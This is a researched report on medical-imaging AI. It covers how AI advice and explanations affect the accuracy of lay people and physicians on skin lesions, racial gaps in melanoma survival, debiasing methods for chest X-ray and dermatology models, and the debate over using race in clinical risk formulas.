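Xu and colleagues gave each participant the AI's answer in one of four forms. One form showed only the predicted diagnosis and the model's confidence. The other three added a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from GPT-4 Vision. The table shows how the advice changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

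| Form of advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The preprint describes a case where the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation presented the mole's features as signs of cancer. A lay person has little basis for doubting such an explanation. The researchers' prompt may also have made GPT-4 Vision's explanations sound more confident, and newer chatbots may give different explanations.

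Whether such advice helps overall depends on how often the model is right. With a model that was right 83% of the time, lay people who had the written explanation gained about 8 points. By the same figures, they would break even if the model were right about 61% of the time, and below that they would do worse than on their own.

Many models are less accurate on dark skin. Suppose a model is right for 83% of lesions on light skin but only 50% on dark skin. If lay people responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would rise by about 8 percentage points on light skin and fall by about 4 on dark skin. The model would widen the gap between light and dark skin by nearly 12 points, even though users treated its advice the same way for everyone. Users might learn to distrust it on dark skin, but only if they found out when it was wrong, which people using a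 chatbot at home seldom do.

Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. Expertise is probably part of the reason, since 320 medical students relied on the AI more on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not fall much, whereas lay people started at about 70%. A fairer test would use diseases that physicians usually recognise.

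Physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, although that difference was not significant. The written explanation did align their confidence more closely with their accuracy. Pham and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer, only three of which measured its effect on people's performance or confidence.

A model's explanations may also be less trustworthy for some patients than others. *Are Explanations Faithful Across Skin Tones?* tested whether the areas that heat maps highlighted drove the predictions of two models. One model's heat maps were about equally faithful on light and dark skin. The second model's heat maps were more faithful on one than the other, but which one depended on the measure.

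Seeing the AI's answer before forming an opinion seems to make people more likely to follow it. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Among physicians who got the written explanation, the share who were deferential was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's answer first. Each participant saw only two or three wrong answers, so a physician who couldn't diagnose those photographs would also count as deferential. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy.

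### Why one model widened the gap and another narrowed it

Xu and colleagues, who include Matthew Groh, argue that the two experiments had different results because the AI models differed in accuracy. The model that was right 47% of the time widened the gap among primary care physicians, while advice that was right about 80% of the time narrowed it. When the advice is often wrong, doctors have to judge each suggestion themselves, which is harder for them on dark skin.

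The explanation is plausible, but the researchers partly determined how accurate the advice was in the physicians' experiment. Their model had a balanced accuracy of only 48% on the four main diseases, with 49% on light skin and 43% on dark. The physicians saw it do much better because the researchers picked photographs it had classified correctly. In a clinic, where cases aren't selected this way, the same model would perform more like the one that widened the gap.

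How much AI helps also depends on the doctor's skill. HealthDay (2026) reports a study in which a recent AI model classified skin lesions better than readers with less than three years' experience but worse than experts with more than ten. A randomised trial covered in the review of skin cancer diagnostics found that AI raised non-expert physicians' accuracy from 43.8% to 53.9%, and that trainees outside dermatology gained most. Such doctors are also the least able to notice when the AI is wrong.

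### From recognising a disease to seeking care

Lutton (2026), in *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses*, reports a randomised study in which lay people viewed photographs of skin problems. Those with an AI tool named the condition correctly 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who searched the web. The AI users were also more confident, but they understood the next steps for care no better than the web searchers.

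A third group received suggestions secretly supplied by dermatologists and reached only 36.2%. AMJ's *AI Skin Conditions Tool Improves Recognition* notes that people misinterpreted even these suggestions, so a better model would not solve the whole problem.

People who feel more confident but know no better what to do may put off seeing a doctor about a melanoma or worry about a harmless mole. The chatbots' frequent false cancer alarms make that worry more likely. How often either happens is unknown, but DHInsights cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which one in three people used AI for health advice.

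### Melanoma stage and survival by race

Misreading a melanoma can kill a patient, mainly by delaying diagnosis. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* reports five-year relative survival above 99% when the cancer is confined to the skin where it started, 76% when it has spread nearby and 35% when it has spread to distant parts of the body. For patients diagnosed between 2015 and 2021, overall survival was 95% among White people and 70% among Black people. This gap is among the largest for any cancer, according to a 2025 American Cancer Society fact sheet.

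Black people die of melanoma far less often than White people because they get it far less often. *Cancer statistics for African American and Black people, 2025* (Saka, Giaquinto and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly death rates of 0.4 per 100,000 for Black men and 3.8 for White men.

Recent figures on melanoma stage by race are harder to find than figures on survival. *Racial Differences in the Prognosis and Survival of Cutaneous Melanoma*, a review of North American studies from 1990 to 2020, found five that gave the stage for Black patients. Of the 948 patients in those studies, 53% were at stage I, 24% at stage II, 13% at stage III and 11% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs.

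By a rough calculation, the broad stage at diagnosis accounts for only about 6 of the 25 percentage points between Black and White patients' survival rates. If stages I and II count as local disease, stage III as nearby spread and stage IV as distant spread, the national survival rates for each would give Black patients a survival rate of about 89%, but their actual rate is 70%.

This probably understates the effect of delay. The five studies are older than the survival figures and may not represent Black patients nationally. "Local" disease includes thin melanomas, which are almost always curable, and thick ones, which are more dangerous. A patient whose doctor dismissed a mole for a year may still have local disease at diagnosis, but with a thicker tumour.

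### Tumour type, access and misread images

Acral melanoma tends to have a worse outcome and makes up a larger share of cases in Black patients (19.4% in the review, against about 1% in White patients), but this can't explain the whole survival gap. Even if every Black patient with acral melanoma died within five years and all the others had the White survival rate, overall survival would be 77%, still above the actual 70%. If the acral share were a third, the highest estimate given earlier, its five-year survival would have to be only about 20% to account for the gap, and its actual survival is far higher.

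Access to care is clearly linked to late diagnosis. *Trends in short-term survival from distant-stage cutaneous melanoma in the United States* cites an analysis of 61,650 patients aged 18 to 64. The cancer had already spread to distant organs in 3.7% of those with insurance other than Medicaid, 10.7% of the uninsured and 15.5% of those on Medicaid. Some of the Medicaid patients may have enrolled because they were already ill, which would exaggerate the difference.

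Poverty is also associated with late diagnosis among White patients, for whom dark skin can't be the reason. *Association Between Area Deprivation Index and Melanoma Stage at Presentation* studied 941 patients, 93% of them White, in one American health system and found that those diagnosed late lived in more deprived areas on average.

Access also matters after diagnosis. Patients who are uninsured or on Medicaid are less likely to get immunotherapy, which has greatly improved survival in advanced melanoma. This can widen the survival gap between patients diagnosed at the same stage, and reading images better would not close it. For cancers in general, Saka and colleagues attribute most of the racial survival gap to socioeconomic differences in access to prevention, early detection and treatment. They note that the gap is smaller in health systems with equal access but does not disappear.

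*Association Between Race/Ethnicity and Survival of Melanoma Patients in the United States* analyzed registry data from 1982 to 2011. After adjusting for stage and other factors, it found that Black patients were no more likely to die than White patients, and their risk of dying of melanoma was 30% lower. But a missed melanoma kills mainly by reaching a later stage, so adjusting for stage removes most of the harm of a misreading from the comparison. The result is therefore compatible with many missed melanomas or with none. The data also come almost entirely from before modern immunotherapy.

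Nobody has measured what share of the survival gap comes from misread images. A registry records the stage of a melanoma but not whether an earlier doctor saw it and called it harmless. Hospital notes may record this, but single hospitals have few cases. *Retrospective chart review of melanoma outcomes in non‐Hispanic black patients* (Edmonds, Miller and Saavedra, 2023) found only 24 Black patients with melanoma in 11 years of University of Virginia records. Poor access and treatment probably matter more than misreading, since they can lower survival both before and after diagnosis, while a misread image does so only by causing delay. But misreading probably plays some part, because doctors report lower biopsy rates for cancers on dark skin.

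AI advice can't have contributed much to the current gap, because these patients were diagnosed by 2021, before chatbots that could read a photograph of a mole were widely available. For people who consult a chatbot about a mole in 2026, the effect on five-year survival won't be measurable until 2031 at the earliest.

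## What removing demographic cues does to accuracy and fairness

Before a model is used, developers can try to debias it by changing its data, training or thresholds to reduce differences in performance between groups. This often narrows those differences on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. It less often improves performance for the group with the worst results, and the differences may widen again at another hospital.

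### Where each method acts

| Method | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing | Before training | Shows the network images from small groups more often |
| Image preprocessing | Before training | Crops, masks or distorts images to weaken demographic cues |
| Synthetic images | Before training | Adds generated images of scarce groups or diseases |
| Worst-group optimisation | During training | Gives more weight to whichever group has the largest error |
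| Adversarial removal | During training | Makes the attribute harder to predict from the embedding |
| Erasure | After training the encoder | Subtracts the attribute from finished embeddings |
| Separate thresholds | After training | Sets a different cut-off for each group |

In adversarial removal, a second network (the adversary) learns to predict a demographic attribute such as race from the embedding while the main network learns to diagnose disease. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its errors and the image encoder to increase them. Shortcut testing weakens the encoding of the attribute in the same way. A class-conditional version compares only patients with the same diagnosis, so the embedding can still reflect that a disease is more common in one group.

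Using separate thresholds requires knowing each patient's group whenever the model runs. *OxEnsemble* (2025) points out that this may not work for imaging, because images don't come with group labels. Rebalancing and adversarial removal usually need such labels only for the training images.

### The test of 3,456 chest X-ray models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston collection MIMIC-CXR. The models covered four findings (a normal X-ray, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung and an enlarged heart) and four attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race together). Each combination of finding and attribute was tested with six training methods, using 12 settings per method and three runs per setting. The methods were ordinary training, rebalancing, worst-group optimisation, the two kinds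 of adversarial removal, and a general technique that averages a network's weights over the course of training.

The researchers measured how much each model's rate of calling sick patients healthy, the error most likely to delay care, differed between groups. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 was as large as 30 percentage points. They also tested how strongly each model encoded demographic attributes and found that stronger encoding of an attribute went with a larger gap. In the table, R is the correlation between encoding strength and gap size, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

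| Finding | Attribute | R |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-ray | Age | 0.82 |
| Normal X-ray | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

Judging by the published p-values, each of these correlations is based on only about 25 to 35 models. They also don't show that encoding causes the gap, because a difference in disease rates between groups could produce both.

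Debiasing worked well by the usual measures when models were tested on new images from the same hospital. The rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups. Worst-group optimisation and adversarial removal of demographic cues could close this gap without much change in AUROC.

When predicting whether an X-ray was normal, models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration. The correlations between the two gaps were −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race. This is the conflict between calibration and equal error rates described earlier. The models with smaller gaps in error rates also had lower F1 scores.

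Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but a small gap in Boston did not reliably predict a small gap elsewhere. Across the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 to −0.50, and it was negative in five combinations and weakly positive in three. Where it is negative, a developer who picks the fairest model at the original hospital tends to get one of the less fair models at the new hospital.

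Yang and colleagues trained a model at Stanford to recognise normal X-rays. Its false positive rate, meaning how often it called abnormal X-rays normal, was almost identical for women and men there. In Boston the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, so the model missed illness in women more often.

Developers usually have no images from the other hospitals where their model will be used, so the researchers looked for a way to choose a model using only the original hospital's data. Models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps at other hospitals, on average, than models with the smallest gaps on the original data. Among the training methods, adversarial removal of demographic information did best.

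This evidence is useful, but its p-values, some as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, make it look stronger than it is. The comparison covers only 42 combinations of collection, finding and attribute, and the test probably treated random resamples as independent data, as in the CheXzero study. Only one of the five outside collections, Stanford's, records race, so only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race. The rest concern age or sex.

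### Who gains when a gap closes

If a model misses disease in 30% of one group and 10% of another, the gap can narrow because the 30% falls or because the 10% rises. The second outcome, called levelling down, helps neither group. Fairness training narrowed the accuracy gap of the melanoma model that Xu and colleagues tested with users, but you can't tell from the gap alone whether accuracy on dark skin rose.

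In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine training methods on the Boston and Stanford collections and found clear levelling down. Three of the methods penalised differences between the groups' scores. At high penalties, error rates became equal across groups, but AUROC fell substantially and calibration worsened. At every penalty level, any gain in sensitivity came with a loss of specificity. No method did better for the worst-off group than simple rebalancing.

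Yang and colleagues, by contrast, closed gaps without much loss of AUROC, even for the group with the lowest AUROC. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues looked for the best compromise among many models instead of increasing one penalty to its extreme. But if a model's gap in missed cases shrinks while it ranks patients no better than before, its scores have probably just moved relative to the threshold. The group with fewer missed cases than before then also gets more false alarms, and setting separate thresholds for each group could have the same effect without retraining.

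Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, set a stricter standard, under which no group may do worse than it does with ordinary training. They first tuned the ordinary model carefully, then compared a dozen or so debiasing methods with it on seven image collections, including two of skin lesions, HAM10000 (grouped by age) and Fitzpatrick17k (grouped by skin type). Most methods did not reliably beat the tuned model. The exception was data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images and often improved both accuracy and fairness.

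Tan and colleagues also found that the training algorithm and its learning rate (how much each step changes the weights) affected the size of the gap. Some published gains from debiasing may therefore come from comparison with a badly tuned model.

*OxEnsemble* favours minimum standards over equality in medicine, for instance a sensitivity of at least 80% in every group. A model that calls everyone healthy has equal sensitivity in all groups, but that sensitivity is zero, so it would fail any such minimum. Levelling down, which means making the model worse for one group to match another, can't help meet a minimum because it doesn't raise the other group's sensitivity.

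### When the cue is informative

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that a fair model may need to encode demographic information. An embedding is demographically invariant if its numbers follow the same distribution in every group, so no probe could tell the groups apart. A model that bases its diagnosis on such an embedding must diagnose the same share of each group as sick, even if the disease is more common in one group.

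A model that calls the same share of two groups sick must make errors if the disease is more common in one group. Suppose 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and the model calls the same share, *q*, of each group sick. Its error rate is at least the difference between *q* and 30% among older patients, and at least the difference between *q* and 10% among younger ones. The two error rates add up to at least 20 percentage points, whatever *q* is and however clear the images are.

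Making a model fully invariant to skin tone can also hide signs of the disease itself. The melanoma feature in the earlier example, with its likelihood ratio of 20, would appear in 4.7% of light-skinned people and 3.1% of dark-skinned people, only because melanoma is more common in the first group. A model that detects the feature perfectly and ignores skin colour would therefore still encode some information about skin tone. To make it fully invariant, developers would have to weaken its detection of the feature.

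Class-conditional invariance avoids this problem because it requires the groups' embeddings to have the same distribution only among the sick and among the healthy. It guarantees equal error rates, so it conflicts with calibration when base rates differ. It can also hide differences in severity, because if the sick patients in one group have more advanced disease, the model has to give a severe case in that group the same embedding as a milder case in the other. Two patients with similar disease then get different scores because of their group, which many people want debiasing to prevent.

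Petersen and colleagues add that encoding demographic information may sometimes help. A model that infers the relevant aspects of sex or ancestry from the image can treat them as matters of degree, which may suit a mixed-race patient better than a threshold chosen by racial category. They call this view highly idealised, and nobody has shown that models generally learn this way.

A 2026 paper that supersedes theirs, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, measured the effects of invariance on standard non-medical datasets. On an income dataset, full invariance lowered AUROC from 0.89 to 0.79 and widened the gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.40, while class-conditional invariance lowered AUROC only to 0.86 and narrowed the gap to 0.08. But on a dataset about crime in American communities, class-conditional invariance left AUROC at 0.85 and widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.28.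 The paper's overall conclusion is the same after including experiments on chest X-rays.

Adversarial removal did best in Yang's test even though full invariance is harmful, probably because it doesn't achieve full invariance. The 2026 paper found that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information, and suggests that they help by discouraging the network from depending on it too strongly. An erasure experiment by Askari and Golnari fits this explanation. When they subtracted the demographic information that a linear probe could read from chest X-ray embeddings, the gaps between age groups narrowed, but a small neural network could still predict sex from one encoder's embeddings with an AUROC of 0.994.

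Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, report that their method removed 59% of the demographic structure from disease embeddings, with a slight loss of AUROC. That percentage measures how much less demographic information the embeddings encode, and patients would benefit only if the model also made fewer errors.

### When removal can help

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* proves that removing an attribute can't improve accuracy on patients who resemble those in the training data. Removal changes a model's predictions only if the model was using the attribute, which means the attribute helped to predict the diagnosis in training. If the new patients have the same makeup, the attribute helps to predict their diagnoses too, so removing it lowers accuracy. The proof assumes unlimited training data, but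 the researchers also tested the claim in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. When training and test images came from the same source, adversarial removal left accuracy about the same or lowered it.

The researchers then introduced bias into one group's training data and tested the networks on unaltered images. Adversarial removal helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias had changed how the disease looked in that group and the attribute was easy to detect. It helped little when the bias had changed disease rates or labels. When the attribute was hard to detect, removal lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the image features that revealed the attribute also carried signs of disease.

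Removing a cue is therefore most justified when the cue is obvious and developers have good reason to think its link to disease won't hold where they will use the model. For example, a link between race and the direction of the X-ray beam might not hold there, but the link between age and an enlarged heart mostly would, since older people get heart disease more often in any hospital.

### Cropping and distorting chest X-rays

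In March 2026, Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple preprocessing could weaken racial cues. They trained networks to detect disease on Boston X-rays, then evaluated them on X-rays from Boston and Stanford. Lung masking blanks out everything except the lungs and a margin around them. Lung cropping cuts the image to a rectangle containing the lungs. Contrast adjustment evens out the brightness in small tiles of the image. The racial gap in the table is the average difference in AUROC between racial groups.

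| Preprocessing | Race AUROC, Stanford | Disease AUROC, Boston | Disease AUROC, Stanford | Racial gap, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Lung masking | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Lung cropping | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which weakened the encoding of race in the Stanford data with almost no loss of accuracy. It is easy to do and seems to do little harm. But reducing the encoding of race didn't reliably narrow the racial gap. Masking reduced encoding the most and left the gap unchanged, while contrast adjustment narrowed the gap nearly as much as cropping without reducing encoding. Differences of about 0.01 may be chance. In the Boston data, a probe predicted race equally well with or without cropping, as one would expect if the lungs themselves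 contain racial cues.

Another option that needs no demographic labels is to distort the training images. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted and shrank them, and applied a fisheye effect. The gap in error rate shrank by about 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. A racial gap of 10 percentage points would fall to about 9.5. For Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, the gap between age groups shrank by 53%, but that dataset had only 272 patients.

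### Synthetic chest X-rays

In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the image generator Stable Diffusion to make chest X-rays from written descriptions, such as "Chest X-ray of a patient showing pneumonia". They generated about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each label. Adding these to the real training images raised one network's AUROC from 0.818 to 0.841 on Stanford X-rays and from 0.813 to 0.821 on Boston ones. Its calibration improved on the Stanford X-rays but worsened slightly on the Boston ones.

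As the researchers raised the synthetic share of the training data from none to all of it, AUROC rose from 0.911 to 0.932 and the racial gap fell from 0.062 to 0.010. Levelling down is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy improved as the gap narrowed. But these figures don't fit with the rest of the paper, where the same type of network trained on real images had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.82 on all four test sets.

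It is also unclear why the synthetic images would make the model fairer. Only about 10% of them had demographic details, so the even mix of diseases may have mattered more than any added diversity. The generator was trained on Stanford's X-rays and labels, and could reproduce their errors. The largest gain in accuracy, from 0.783 to 0.902, was on synthetic test images, so it shows little about real patients.

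### Repainting the skin around a mole

Developers can change the cue directly in skin images. CAMEO, a September 2026 method by Attia and Mukherjee, trains a network on extra copies of lesions with the surrounding skin repainted. This made the network's classifications much less sensitive to background colour, with almost no loss of accuracy. Across five training runs, ordinary networks lost an average of 8.2 points of accuracy when the test lesions had repainted skin, while CAMEO networks lost 2.1.

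The researchers also tried adversarial removal, using the brightness of the image's border as a stand-in for skin tone. The resulting network correctly classified 73.4% of lesions on repainted skin, compared with 81.0% for CAMEO and an average of 74.5% for ordinary networks. Adversarial training did not measurably reduce the network's reliance on the background, perhaps because border brightness is a crude measure of skin tone. An early version of CAMEO that filled the background with one flat colour did far worse, at 56.4%, and the researchers conclude that the flat colour had become a new shortcut.

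CAMEO's gains were on artificial backgrounds, and it did hardly any better than the ordinary network on real images of dark skin. Repainting leaves the lesions unchanged, and most of them came from light-skinned patients, so the network still trains on few examples of melanoma on dark skin. Attia and Mukherjee chose not to generate whole images of dark skin because a generator would have to learn those lesions from photographs, and very few exist.

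## Whether a diagnosis should take race or skin tone into account

The debiasing methods above mostly treat a demographic cue as something to get rid of. Some economists and doctors argue that leaving out a cue like race makes care worse, including for the patients whom the removal is supposed to protect. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. A patient's race or skin tone helps to predict disease, even after the doctor has taken everything else into account.
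2. A better prediction leads to a better decision about whether to test or treat.
3. Using race does no other harm large enough to outweigh the better decisions.

If all three are true, a doctor who ignores race harms patients.

### The economists' argument

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, make the case in its most general form. Suppose a doctor knows some facts *x* about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, and wants to choose the treatment *t* with the highest expected benefit. Let U(t, x, r) be the average benefit of that treatment for patients with those facts and race *r*. A doctor who ignores race has to choose one treatment, t\*, for everyone with the same facts. A doctor who uses race can choose separately for each group, and then

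$$\max_t U(t,x,r)\;\ge\;U(t^*,x,r)\quad\text{for every } r$$

A doctor who uses race can still choose t\*, so no racial group does worse, and a group does better whenever t\* isn't its best treatment. Manski and colleagues therefore conclude that patients of all races benefit. They write that race is "not a particularly special covariate", since the same reasoning applies to age or any other fact that predicts illness. The conclusion also held when they added a second period, in which society can act on the systemic causes of disease.

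The inequality is hard to dispute, but it depends on two assumptions that can be false. One is that the doctor's estimates of benefit are right for the patients who come to this clinic, and the other is that treating one patient doesn't use up a treatment another needs.

### How much race adds to risk estimates

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, calculated the benefit of using race in three formulas that estimate a patient's risk of heart disease, breast cancer or lung cancer. They made a race-blind version of each formula by calculating each person's risk as if the person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaging the results, giving more weight to groups that were more common among people with the same other risk factors.

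They counted the benefit of treating or screening someone who has the disease as 1, and the cost of treating or screening anyone as *c*. A person with risk *r* gains *r* − *c* on average from being treated or screened, so the doctor should treat or screen whenever the risk is above *c*. The usual 7.5% threshold for statins implies a cost of 0.075.

The race-blind estimates were often far off. They were too low for Black people's risk of heart disease and lung cancer, and too high for Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer. Yet using race improved decisions very little:

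| Decision | People who get the same decision either way | Gain from using race, per 10,000 people | Benefit of the race-blind formula, per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statins to prevent heart disease | 98% | 2.0 | 388 |
| Drugs to prevent breast cancer | 97% | 0.49 | 11 |
| CT scans for lung cancer | 95% | 1.76 | 158 |

Adding race doesn't change the decision for most people, because their risk is too far from the threshold. Those whose decision does change were near the threshold, where treating and not treating are about equally good, so the change matters little to them. In the heart disease example, about 200 people in 10,000 get a different decision and share a gain of 2.0, so on average they are only about one percentage point from the threshold. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the diseases. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes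 Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) had found the same pattern for diabetes.

Race matters more when treatment is scarce. If there were only enough statins for people whose risk is above 12%, roughly the riskiest quarter, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 to the 533 that Black patients would gain without it. Patients just below that cutoff would clearly benefit from treatment, so leaving out the wrong ones does considerable harm. But each extra place for a Black patient comes from someone else, so the economists' guarantee that nobody loses no longer holds. *Predictably unequal*, a 2020 paper on fairness in clinical prediction, calls such decisions polar because nearly everyone would prefer the same outcome, and treats fairness between groups as a concern mainly for these decisions.

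The gains from using race were small even though these calculations assume that the formulas with race are correct, which favours using it. These results may not carry over to images. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* distinguishes models that diagnose current disease from models that predict future disease. Statin formulas predict future disease from weak evidence. A doctor looking at a mole usually has stronger evidence, so skin tone adds less information. But melanoma rates differ between groups by far more than heart disease rates do.

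### Two patients with the same lesion

Suppose Anna has light skin and Grace has dark skin, and a dermatologist finds the same feature in a mole on each woman's back. The feature is 4.6 times as likely in a melanoma as in a harmless mole, whatever the skin tone (the likelihood ratio calculated earlier for dermoscopy). The clinic advises a biopsy when the risk of melanoma is above 5%. Whether Grace is advised to have one depends on which base rate the dermatologist starts from.

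| Source of the base rate | Anna's base rate | Anna's risk | Grace's base rate | Grace's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, by skin tone | 3% | 12% | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| Population, ignoring skin tone | 1.6% | 7% | 1.6% | 7% |
| Clinic, if family doctors refer both groups by the same standard | 19% | 52% | 1.1% | 5% |
| Clinic, from its own records | 19% | 52% | 4% | 16% |

The population rates are the illustrative ones from the earlier Bayes example, with half the population dark-skinned. The 19% is close to the malignant share among suspicious lesions in the trial described earlier. If family doctors refer light- and dark-skinned patients by the same standard, the 20-fold gap in odds is the same in the clinic, and Grace is almost exactly at the threshold. The last row is for a hypothetical clinic where referral is stricter for dark-skinned patients and 4 of the last 100 lesions referred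 on dark skin were melanomas.

If that 4% is right, about 160 of every 1,000 patients like Grace have melanoma, and a dermatologist who uses the population rate sends all 1,000 home. At a 5% threshold, one missed melanoma counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, so biopsying everyone would be much better, even though about 840 of the biopsies would find no melanoma.

Ignoring skin tone can hurt Grace too. Suppose she uses a phone app at home and no doctor has picked out her mole, so her true risk is 0.7%. An app that ignores skin tone would estimate her risk at 7% and send 1,000 people like her for biopsies to find about seven melanomas.

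Anna gets her biopsy in every row. The errors fall on Grace, as a missed cancer at the clinic or a needless biopsy at home. Brown and colleagues warn that relying on a demographic shortcut is likely to amplify errors for atypical patients, such as dark-skinned people with melanoma. The economists' inequality doesn't protect Grace, because the dermatologist who sends her home does use skin tone, but with rates from the wrong population.

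The right base rate is hard to estimate. With 4 melanomas in 100 lesions, the 95% interval for Grace's base rate runs from about 1% to 10%, so her risk could be anywhere from 5% to 34%. Few clinics can estimate it more precisely, because a single hospital sees so few Black patients with melanoma. Here even a 5% risk roughly justifies a biopsy. With a slightly weaker finding, the low end of the range wouldn't justify one, and the dermatologist would have to decide without knowing whether Grace's risk was high enough.

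### What race stands in for

Anna and Grace have different base rates for melanoma because their skin tones differ, but the registries that supply those rates record race. A light-skinned woman recorded as Black would be given the rate for Black people, although her skin may protect her from the sun little better than Anna's does. For judging melanoma risk, asking how easily someone burns is more useful than asking their race.

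For other diseases, race is a proxy for ancestry or living conditions. *Ethnic diversity in precision medicine* notes that neither race nor ethnicity is a precise proxy for genetic variation, though both are associated with differences in environment, behaviour and access to care. A rough proxy still carries some information, so its roughness alone is a good reason to replace it only when a direct measurement is available. Manski agrees with much of this. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, he concedes that racial categories miss nuances, and he and Mullahy describe the need for race as temporary, until doctors can measure factors such as pollution exposure.

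Some formulas already leave out race, including PREVENT, the American Heart Association's newer heart risk calculator. According to *Exploring the Complexity of Considering Race in the Practice of Medicine*, PREVENT uses the patient's zip code to estimate how deprived their neighbourhood is.

Past underdiagnosis can also make the recorded base rate too low, even when race is a good proxy, as with cystic fibrosis. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes a related problem in emergency departments, where models learned from doctors' admission decisions, which may reflect unequal treatment as well as illness. The study found that including race could lead a model to underestimate the chance of admission for some groups, and suggested using race to check models for unfairness rather than to make predictions.

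The effect of biased records depends on the size of the recorded gap. The earlier comparison of melanoma deaths suggested that the true gap between Black and White Americans might be as small as sevenfold. With a base rate a seventh of Anna's 3%, Grace's risk would be about 2%, still well under the threshold. For her, taking the rate from the wrong population is a much bigger mistake than trusting biased records. Biased records would matter more for a disease with a smaller recorded gap, where a few missed cases could account for most of it.

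Some critics reject the third premise, that using race does no other serious harm. Jones and Cerdeña, who replied to Manski in The EDU Ledger, argue that using race in medicine legitimizes the idea that race is real, and Jones calls this "a pernicious precedent". A doctor writing in Undark's *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) describes a smaller harm: at the end of a visit built around the patient, the doctor had to guess or ask how to answer the heart risk calculator's question, "Black, White, or other?"

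Calculations like those of Coots and colleagues leave out such harms, which nobody has measured. But the smaller the gain from using race, the less harm it takes to outweigh it. If the gain is 2 per 10,000, a small loss of trust could be enough. Sending Grace home with a 16% risk of melanoma is a much larger loss, and a doctor would need a much stronger reason to accept it.

### Race in clinical formulas

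The most influential criticism of race in clinical formulas came from Darshali Vyas and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020. They collected race-adjusted formulas from across American medicine and found that the adjustments often steered attention or resources away from Black patients. A kidney stone score, for example, added 3 points out of a possible 13 if the patient was not Black. Its developers hadn't explained why race should matter, and a later test on other patients found that race didn't predict stones. Vyas and colleagues proposed that anyone using such an adjustment ask whether the evidence for it is sound, whether the racial difference has a plausible cause, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequality.

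Their best-known example is kidney function. Laboratories use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood. A standard 2009 equation multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the original studies had higher creatinine at the same measured kidney function. This raised a Black patient's result of 18 to 20.9. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so this patient would have had to get sicker before starting. The review *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* credits Vyas and colleagues with documenting that the race-corrected equations overestimate Black patients' kidney function and contribute to delays in getting onto the transplant list.

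In 2021 a new equation dropped race. Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared each equation's estimates with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median errors, in millilitres per minute adjusted for body size:

| Equation | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
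| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

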